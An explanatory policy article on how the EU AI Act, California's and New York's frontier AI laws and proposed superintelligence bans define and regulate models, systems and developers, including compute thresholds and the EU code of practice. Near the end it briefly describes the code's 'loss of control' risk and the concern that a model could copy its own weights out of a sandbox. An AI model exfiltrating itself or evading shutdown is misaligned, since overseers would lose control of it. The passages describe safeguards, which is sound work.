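# Model, system or developer: what the EU AI Act and US frontier AI laws regulate, and what a superintelligence ban could learn from them

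## What are a model, a system and a developer, and why does a law have to choose?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the companies that build it, but they differ in how they decide when those duties apply. Some tests are based on a trained model, for example on how much computation went into it. Others are based on a finished product or the size of the company behind it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses several tests at once. California and New York have since passed narrower laws aimed at the largest developers, and proposals from 2025 and 2026 would ban "superintelligence", roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. All of these laws and proposals depend on a few technical terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

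### How a model becomes a system

Nearly all current general-purpose AI uses neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets the weights. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

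The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the network a broad base of information. Post-training then adjusts the same weights for particular purposes. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on a specific dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

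All this produces an AI model, which in practice is a file of numbers plus a plan for combining them. The model does nothing until software runs it, so engineers surround it with an interface that takes in requests and returns answers, standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters for harmful content, a search tool and perhaps a database of documents. The part of this software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies to work with is called scaffolding. The whole working product is an AI system. For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combined several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other components. One model can also be part of thousands of systems, since any retailer or bank can build its customer-service chatbot on another company's model.

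Extra computation at the time of use can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights. A user can let the model write out a long chain of intermediate steps, or have it try a problem many times and combine the attempts. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite Qwen3-4B, a small open model that performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once engineers ran it with a technique of this sort. Scaffolding can also improve results without changing the weights. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. These are selected examples, and Goemans and colleagues concede that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance the frontier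 of capability. But some do, and the company that builds them may not be the one that trained the model.

The boundary between a model and the rest of the system is less settled than this account suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found their definitions ambiguous about where that boundary lies. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers) and their architecture, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface and the configuration that connects them. Under that definition, fine-tuning changes the model because it changes the weights, while rewriting the system prompt changes only the system, even if the product then behaves quite differently.

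The distinction between a model and a system has mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible because components they had added to the underlying model drew out the behaviour. In 2023, by contrast, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, but these did not change the model's weights, which the disputed data may already have affected.

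"Developer" is the hardest of the three terms to define. One company may pre-train a model, another may fine-tune it (lawyers call this company a downstream modifier), and a third may build the product that customers see. Or a single company may do all of this and use the result only internally. *EU AI Act unpacked #1* (2024), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that under the EU Act the duties for a model continue after someone builds it into a system, so different companies can owe different duties for the same product.

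### Measuring a training run

Most of these laws need a way to pick out the most powerful models, and legislators have mostly settled on training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the usual kind of language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments on which the model trains. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI models, explains the factor of 6. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how to adjust each weight takes about four more, which brings the total to six. In some large models, known as mixtures of experts, each token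 passes through only part of the network, so N counts only the parameters active for a given token.

Take an invented model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters (500 billion) and a training set of 1.33 × 10^14 tokens (133 trillion):

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.33 × 10^14) ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow a calculation from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 94 days to train the invented model. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, which would put the true figure between 2.8 × 10^26 and 5.2 × 10^26 operations,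 well above both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 used in California and New York.

A compute threshold appeals to legislators mainly because a developer planning a large training run knows roughly how much compute it will take before it starts, whereas test scores exist only once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that cloud companies can verify the figure without seeing a model's design, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. A high threshold also keeps most small firms out of scope without a special exemption, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million.

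But compute is only an indirect measure of what legislators care about. More compute reliably lowers a model's error on its training task. Lower error tends to bring greater abilities, sometimes in jumps, and how much harm those abilities do depends on who uses them and how well society has prepared. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call the measure "only a very crude proxy for risk". They cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If that held for the invented model, it could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^27 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP while its official compute count barely rose.

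Even which computation to count is disputed. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the computation when they wrote. The EU Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The EU's choice looks better now than it did in 2024, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Neither method counts computation at the time of use.

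### Object, duty-holder and trigger

Arguments about whether to "regulate models or companies" often treat three decisions as one. The regulated object is the thing whose properties determine whether a law applies, such as a model above a compute threshold. The duty-holder is the person or company that must obey the law and faces the penalty for breaking it. The trigger is the event that starts the duty. A model cannot be fined, so even a law whose regulated object is a model must assign the duty to a person or company.

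US aircraft regulation keeps these decisions separate. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes two approvals that the Federal Aviation Administration gives. A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft and its component parts, and a production certificate approves the manufacture of duplicates under that design. The object is a design in the first case and a manufacturing operation in the second, even if one manufacturer holds both certificates. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before it flies. For that certificate, the object is a single aircraft, the duty falls on its operator, and the trigger is flight.

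The parallel with AI is loose. A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so there is little to check for a production certificate. Companies that license a model also often alter it, whereas airlines do not usually redesign their aircraft's wings.

Still, the same separation works for AI, and a legislature can change one decision without changing the others. Suppose the object is the invented model at 4 × 10^26 FLOP and the duty-holder is the company that trained it. The duty might begin when training starts, when the company's own staff first use the model, or when the company releases it. If the trigger is release, the law would never cover a model that the company keeps internal, even though the object and duty-holder are unchanged. The legislature could also keep release as the trigger but place the duty on the firm that builds a chatbot on the model.

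A law can also define the object it regulates by properties other than compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, lists four kinds of property that a threshold could use: the developer's characteristics (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests, and its impact (such as how many commercial users depend on it). Legislators can also combine thresholds, as California and New York did by adding a revenue threshold for companies to a compute threshold for models.

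### The four laws, and why a ban is different

Three enacted laws and one vetoed bill make these choices in different ways:

- The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers both systems and general-purpose models; its duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.
- California's SB 1047 would have attached safety duties to very large models, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
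- California's SB 53, which according to the law firm Alston & Bird became law on 29 September 2025, has been in effect since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, under a final version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Davis Polk reports.

New York has begun preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by the day the law takes effect. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

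The state laws rely mainly on disclosure, and choosing the wrong thing to regulate does less harm in a disclosure law than in a ban. If a compute threshold covers an enormous model that can only forecast the weather, a disclosure law requires its developer to file unnecessary paperwork, while a ban stops anyone from building it. Missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake. Officials then lack information that a disclosure law would have given them, though they may still get it elsewhere, but a ban with the same gap leaves developers free to build the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

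Heim and Koessler draw a general rule from this, that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final the requirement attached to it should be. On the same reasoning, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute thresholds should not determine when a risky activity may go ahead. This counts against defining what a ban forbids by compute alone, but it is a weaker objection to using compute as a first filter before closer examination.

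Strict rules also give people more reason to dodge them. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of workshops on frontier AI regulation, point to banking, where American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and some customers therefore split a large payment into several smaller ones. A developer facing an outright prohibition, rather than a reporting requirement, would have far more to gain from counting one training run as several.

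A ban on superintelligence also has a timing problem. It forbids a level of ability, and nobody can test for an ability before something has it. Compute can be known in advance, but it is a cruder measure. Scaffolding and computation at the time of use also add abilities, so a developer could test a model at the end of training and find nothing forbidden, and the capability could still appear months later in a system that a different company built.

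## How does the EU AI Act separate models from systems?

Of the four laws, only the EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. A company can fall under one set or both. Lawmakers began with a bill about products and added the rules for models after ChatGPT appeared.

### From a product law to two tracks

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the law in 2021. The proposal covered only systems and sorted them by the risk of their use. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the original categories as unacceptable, high and limited risk. Sorting by use works for a tool with one job, such as software that screens job applications, but it works badly for a large language model that can also write poetry and debug code, because the developer cannot know which of these tasks a customer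 will want.

The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, and the European Parliament both had to approve the bill, and they proposed different changes. The Council's version added "general purpose AI systems", so it still regulated systems. European Sources Online dates that version to 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time Parliament settled its own position on 14 June 2023, attention had moved to the underlying models, and Parliament added duties for the makers of "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 put the new duties in a separate chapter on "general-purpose AI models" and left the rules for systems largely in place. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the final law, links this addition to the rapid spread of generative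 AI.

The EU has since amended the Act once, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed some duties, added two prohibitions and gave the Commission more power over certain systems. It did not change the definitions of a system or a general-purpose model.

### What counts as a system, and what counts as a model

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines an AI system in point (1) as a machine-based system with several further features:

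- It operates with some autonomy, though the level can vary.
- It "may" adapt after deployment. Because of that word, a system whose weights never change after release still counts.
- It has objectives, which can be explicit or implicit.
- It infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A payroll program that only applies rules a programmer wrote does not do this.
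- Its outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Read alone, most of this could also describe a bare model once someone runs it. Article 3 contains 70 definitions, but none defines "AI model". The closest is point (63), which defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of systems by other companies. The definition mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, but only as an example of how such a model is made. It applies however the model is released, but excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

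The definition in point (63) contains no compute figure. The threshold of 10^25 operations only determines which general-purpose models the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. Under Recital 98's rough guide to generality, a model should qualify if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example. An enormous model that can only forecast the weather would not meet the definition, however much computation went into it.

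The line between model and system comes from the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*. A model is an essential component of a system but is not a system on its own. Someone has to add further components, "such as for example a user interface", to make a system. The recital gives legal certainty as the reason for the distinction. But recitals explain the articles of an EU law and are not binding, so the boundary between the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems depends on explanatory text and on the term "AI model", which the Act never defines.

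A system is itself general-purpose under point (66) of Article 3 if it is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of another system. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 100*, this range of uses must come from the model. ChatGPT clearly qualifies, but a bank's chatbot that runs on the same model and answers only questions about accounts does not. The test is what the system can do rather than what the bank wants it for, so a bank whose chatbot will also write a customer's school essay has a weaker case that its system isn't general-purpose.

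### The rules for systems

Most duties fall on the provider or the deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for money or for free. A retailer that hires a software firm to build a chatbot and offers it under its own brand is therefore the provider. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Only systems have deployers, because nobody can use a model until it is part of a system.

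Models and systems also come under the Act in different ways. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service", which applies only to systems, means supplying a system to a deployer for first use or starting to use it oneself. A company that builds a recruitment tool for its own human resources department can therefore come under the Act without selling anything.

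A provider's or deployer's duties then depend mainly on what the system is for. The dates below include the changes in the Digital Omnibus.

| Category | What puts a system in it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A practice on a short list, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025; two added practices from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, by use (Article 6 and Annex III) | A listed use, such as recruitment or border control | 2 December 2027 |
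| High-risk, by product (Article 6 and Annex I) | A safety role in a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Talking to people, generating synthetic media, recognising emotions | 2 August 2026; a marking duty for older generators from 2 December 2026 |

A system outside all these categories has almost no duties under the Act.

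The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the systems meet the requirements before supplying them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the systems in use. The transparency duties are lighter. A provider must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. A deployer must tell people when it is using a system to detect their emotions.

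Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but even a strong ability to find unknown flaws in software does not make an agent high-risk. The rules for models depend instead on what a model can do.

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them mainly because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. According to European Parliament Research, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026. The chapter on models, which lawmakers added late, is already enforceable, while the high-risk rules, the core of the original proposal, will not apply for another year or more.

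### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 is the Act's only outright prohibition, so it is the closest thing in EU law to a precedent for banning superintelligence. The first practice it bans, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, is using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Other banned practices include inferring emotions at work or school and scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

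For most of these practices, Article 5 forbids placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the scope in the same terms. Article 5 does not forbid building the system. A company could train a model that is exceptionally good at manipulation and measure that ability in its laboratory without breaching Article 5. It would breach the article if it sold a manipulative system in the EU or used one there, even in its own operations.

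The two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 make this choice explicit. They cover systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. According to the Digital Omnibus, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. A provider may not supply a system that is meant to produce the forbidden material. It also may not supply one where two things are true together:

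1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

Suppose a company trains an image model that could produce these pictures, then builds it into an app whose filters reliably block them. Both steps are lawful. If a second company sells a "nudification" app built on the same model without filters, it breaches Article 5. A photographer who gets around the first company's filters to make such a picture for a client breaches it as a deployer. A teenager who does the same at home for personal use is not a deployer and so does not breach Article 5, though other laws, including criminal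 law, might still apply.

So EU law makes capability one element of a prohibition, but a system with that capability is legal if it has adequate safeguards. That works for image generators, because the harm comes from particular pictures and a filter can stop them. It would work poorly for a ban whose supporters fear the capability itself and doubt that anyone's safeguards would hold. Such a ban could borrow the test of a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, but it would have to apply earlier than any prohibition in Article 5.

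The safeguards that the Omnibus suggests also apply to both models and systems. Some change the model, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse requests, while output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection are part of the system. The duty falls on the system's provider, but a provider that builds on another company's model may have no practical way to make the changes to the model.

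The treaty basis of these prohibitions may help explain why they are limited to the market. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that, apart from some rules on law enforcement, they rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for its internal market. That purpose easily covers a rule about which products companies may sell, but a rule about what a laboratory may train and keep to itself would be harder to justify on the same basis. The EU might still find an argument for such a rule, or another legal basis.

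Changing the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 takes legislation, whereas the Commission can amend some other provisions on its own, including the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold for systemic risk. Even so, the legislature signed the new prohibitions less than two years after the Act came into force, after nudification apps had become a public scandal. Authorities have little experience enforcing the older prohibitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after those took effect, found that no authority had announced any action under them. Nobody yet knows how a court would treat a company that denied its product was manipulative, let alone superintelligent.

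### Where the two tracks meet

Since every general-purpose model that reaches a user does so inside some system, the Act needs rules for the points where the tracks join.

The simplest case is a company that builds its own model into its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under Recital 97, the model counts as being on the market once the system is on the market or in service, with an exception for some purely internal uses. The company then has duties for both the model and the system. Without this rule, it could argue that it had put only the system on the market and that the model never left its servers.

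The Act calls a company that builds a product on another company's model a downstream provider. This company did not train the model and cannot inspect its inner workings, so Article 53 requires the model's provider to give it enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet the downstream company's obligations. Annex XII lists the details, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, and input and output formats. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide this information unless the model poses systemic risk.

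Article 25 adds a stronger duty when the product is high-risk. Its provider and each of its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The original Act applied this duty to suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The Omnibus added suppliers of AI models by name, as the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows, so model developers can no longer argue that the clause covers only suppliers of other parts. It also made a breach of the duty punishable by a fine.

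Article 25 also moves the provider's duties from one company to another. A distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

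If an employer sets up a general office assistant to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system and takes on all of a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply. The assistant's original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the employer targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, which would leave the employer with all the provider's duties and no right under that provision to the information it needs.

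Article 25 concerns changes to systems. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model falls under a different rule, which can make it the provider of the modified model.

Supervision also depends on whether the model and the system come from the same provider. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems. When a system was built on the same provider's model, *Article 75* of the original EU AI Act let the AI Office monitor the system too, so that a single body could examine both. The Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, and to systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. A group therefore cannot change supervisors by putting its model in one subsidiary and its product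 in another.

The Omnibus excludes four kinds of systems from the AI Office's power over systems built on a provider's own model: those related to regulated products, those for critical infrastructure, those for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. Where the AI Office is in charge, it can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, accept binding commitments and impose fines.

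Under these rules the AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and the model inside it. If a retailer builds a chatbot on the same model, the AI Office still supervises the model, but a national authority supervises the chatbot. The two chatbots might behave almost identically, but their supervisors differ because only ChatGPT comes from the same company as the model. So even the law with the most elaborate rules for models and systems relies on the identity of the developer to determine who enforces them.

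### Agents and bundled products

The Act assumes a fairly orderly chain, in which one company makes a model, another builds a system and a third uses it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's roles suggest. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the legal scholar Fabian Teichmann sorts the participants into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, a finer division than provider and deployer.

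Models are hard to separate from systems when developers bundle them with other software. Recital 97 lists application programming interfaces, or APIs, among the ways to place a model on the market. Through an API, a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and receives the answers. But developers now often include much more than a model. They may route each request to one of several models, add hidden instructions, filter the answers and run web searches. Such a product has most of the parts of a system but no chat window or other user interface, which is the recital's one example of a component that a model needs to become a system. The Act does not settle whether the product is a model or a system, though it would be a system under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, in which models plus an interface and configuration make a system.

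Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, are easier to classify but harder to regulate. An agent is a system, and the Omnibus treats it as one, but its categories overlap. A new annex lists codes for the kinds of AI system that an outside assessor is qualified to check. One code covers systems based on general-purpose models, which already includes most current agents. Another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The annex is only an administrative list for assessors, but the overlap suggests that lawmakers had not settled where agents belong.

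Calling an agent a system creates a larger problem, because a company can add a dangerous ability and have almost no obligation under the Act to assess it. Suppose a start-up licenses a model, adds scaffolding that makes it far better at breaking into computer networks, and sells the result as a general assistant for technical staff. The start-up has not changed the model's weights. Its product is not built for a prohibited practice and probably does not have a listed high-risk purpose, so the start-up owes little beyond the transparency duties. The model's developer owes duties for the model and may have to anticipate what others will build on it.

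According to the recital, the Act separates models from systems so that companies know which rules apply to them. In ordinary cases, they do. A retailer that builds a chatbot on another company's model knows it need not document how the model was trained, and the model's developer knows it need not assess every shop that uses the model. If the law treated a model and everything around it as one object, lawmakers would have to decide which company is responsible for the whole, and a small firm could be held liable for a training run it had never seen.

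When one company makes both the model and the system, it owes both sets of duties and, after the Omnibus, usually answers to one supervisor, so it makes little difference whether a router or a search tool belongs to the model or the system. Uncertainty about the boundary is a problem when the work is split between companies, because the classification then determines whether anyone has to examine an ability that appeared only after the model left its developer.

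## What must makers of the most capable models do under EU law?

For the most capable general-purpose models, EU law places responsibility mainly on the provider, the company that trained the model. The provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Most large Western developers have also signed a code of practice that commits them to testing their models with the kinds of tools and software that other companies are likely to add. A provider's duties depend on which of two tiers its model falls into, and the tier depends mostly on training compute.

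### Two tiers of model

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no compute figure, so the Commission supplied one in its guidelines of July 2025. *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a note from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, says a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

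The 10^23 FLOP figure roughly matches the one billion parameters that Recital 98 suggests as a guide. A model of exactly that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens, by the formula compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission illustrated the test with eight models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

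The test is only indicative. The trade publication PYMNTS notes that a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even if its training took as much compute as a language model's. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

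The upper tier consists of models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The invented model from the first section uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP, 40 times that threshold, and would cross it on the third day of its 94-day training run.

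Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well before a large run, so they usually know early that a model will meet the condition. The developer of the invented model would probably have to notify the Commission before training finished, when there would be little to test.

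The provider may argue, with its notification, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, the provider might show that the model was trained inefficiently and scores far below the current leading models. It must support this argument with evidence, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier.

This argument should get easier to make for a model just over the threshold, because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, while the threshold stays at 10^25. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the threshold, which applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon no longer cover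 the right models.

The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Whether a model is classed as posing systemic risk can therefore depend on the products and customers around it as well as on its weights. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

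### What each tier requires

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation about the model and its training, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream providers the information described in the previous section;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

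Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless their model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models:

- **Evaluation.** The provider tests the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
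- **Risk reduction.** It assesses and mitigates systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Incident reports.** It tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes.
- **Security.** It protects both the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it.

A model that was already on the market before these duties began in August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

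The model's provider has all four duties, but its duty to report serious incidents depends on the systems that use the model. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to certain harms, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A model provider may therefore have to report an incident involving a product that another company built.

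### Testing a model as part of a system

Article 55 does not explain how to test a model or how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) provides these details. Independent experts drafted the chapter after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

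A recital to the chapter limits it to providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems". In the next sentence, however, signatories recognise that their assessments should also cover the design of the system around the model, any other software that might contain it, and the computing power available when people use the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The chapter's rules on testing put this into practice. Measure 3.2 requires signatories to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations. Under an appendix, testers should draw out the model's full abilities by fine-tuning it and by methods such as "adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". They must get at least as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could, and they must "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". That context includes any integration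 the signatory is planning or considering. It also includes integrations already in use for similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model.

If a developer's new model is likely to be used in agents like Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which finds software flaws, testing it in a plain chat window would not satisfy the code. The developer would have to connect it to tools like Big Sleep's and see what software it could break. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model too.

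The same approach applies after release, when a signatory that builds its own model into its own products monitors the model there under Measure 3.5. Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and Measure 7.6 requires an update if that explanation no longer holds. Possible grounds for an update include "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" and a material change in how the model is built into systems. If the signatory makes the change deliberately and plans to put it on the market, it must complete the new assessment first. Measure 10.1 also requires the signatory to keep a record of how the model fits into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

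To make this work, the code's drafters broadened the meaning of "model". Their glossary treats versions "with access to different tools" as versions of one model, so if a signatory gives its model a web browser, its assessment must cover that version too. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, adding the browser would change only the system.

This partly covers the start-up in the previous section that makes a licensed model far better at breaking into networks. The model's developer must anticipate such products, and its safety margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". But the developer can only test with scaffolding that exists or that its staff can imagine. If the start-up invents a better technique a year later, it has no general duty to tell the developer. The developer may learn of it through its own monitoring or from news reports.

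### A condition on development

Measure 4.2 is the part of the code closest to a ban. Signatories commit not to develop, release or use a model unless they find its systemic risks acceptable. The prohibitions in Article 5 cover selling and using systems, whereas this commitment extends to building a model.

To decide what risk is acceptable, a signatory must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. At least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. Every signatory must do this for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

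The code still falls well short of a legal prohibition. Each company writes its own criteria and judges its own model against them, although it must justify both to the AI Office. The code also does not require a company to stop training. The responses it lists for unacceptable risk are keeping the model off the market or withdrawing it, adding safeguards, and assessing the risk again. A company that always concluded that better safeguards were enough could keep building more capable models.

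### Security, incidents and signatories

Signatories to the code commit to security measures that can withstand, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. They also commit to treating the model itself as a possible insider threat and reducing the risk that it copies its own weights to another computer. For example, they can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment it is not supposed to be able to leave.

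For serious incidents, the first report is due quickly once a signatory learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

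A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the clock.

The code does not bind companies that have not signed it, but they must show the European Commission by other means that they comply with the law. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, and signing reduces a company's paperwork. But signing does not guarantee compliance, because under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence.

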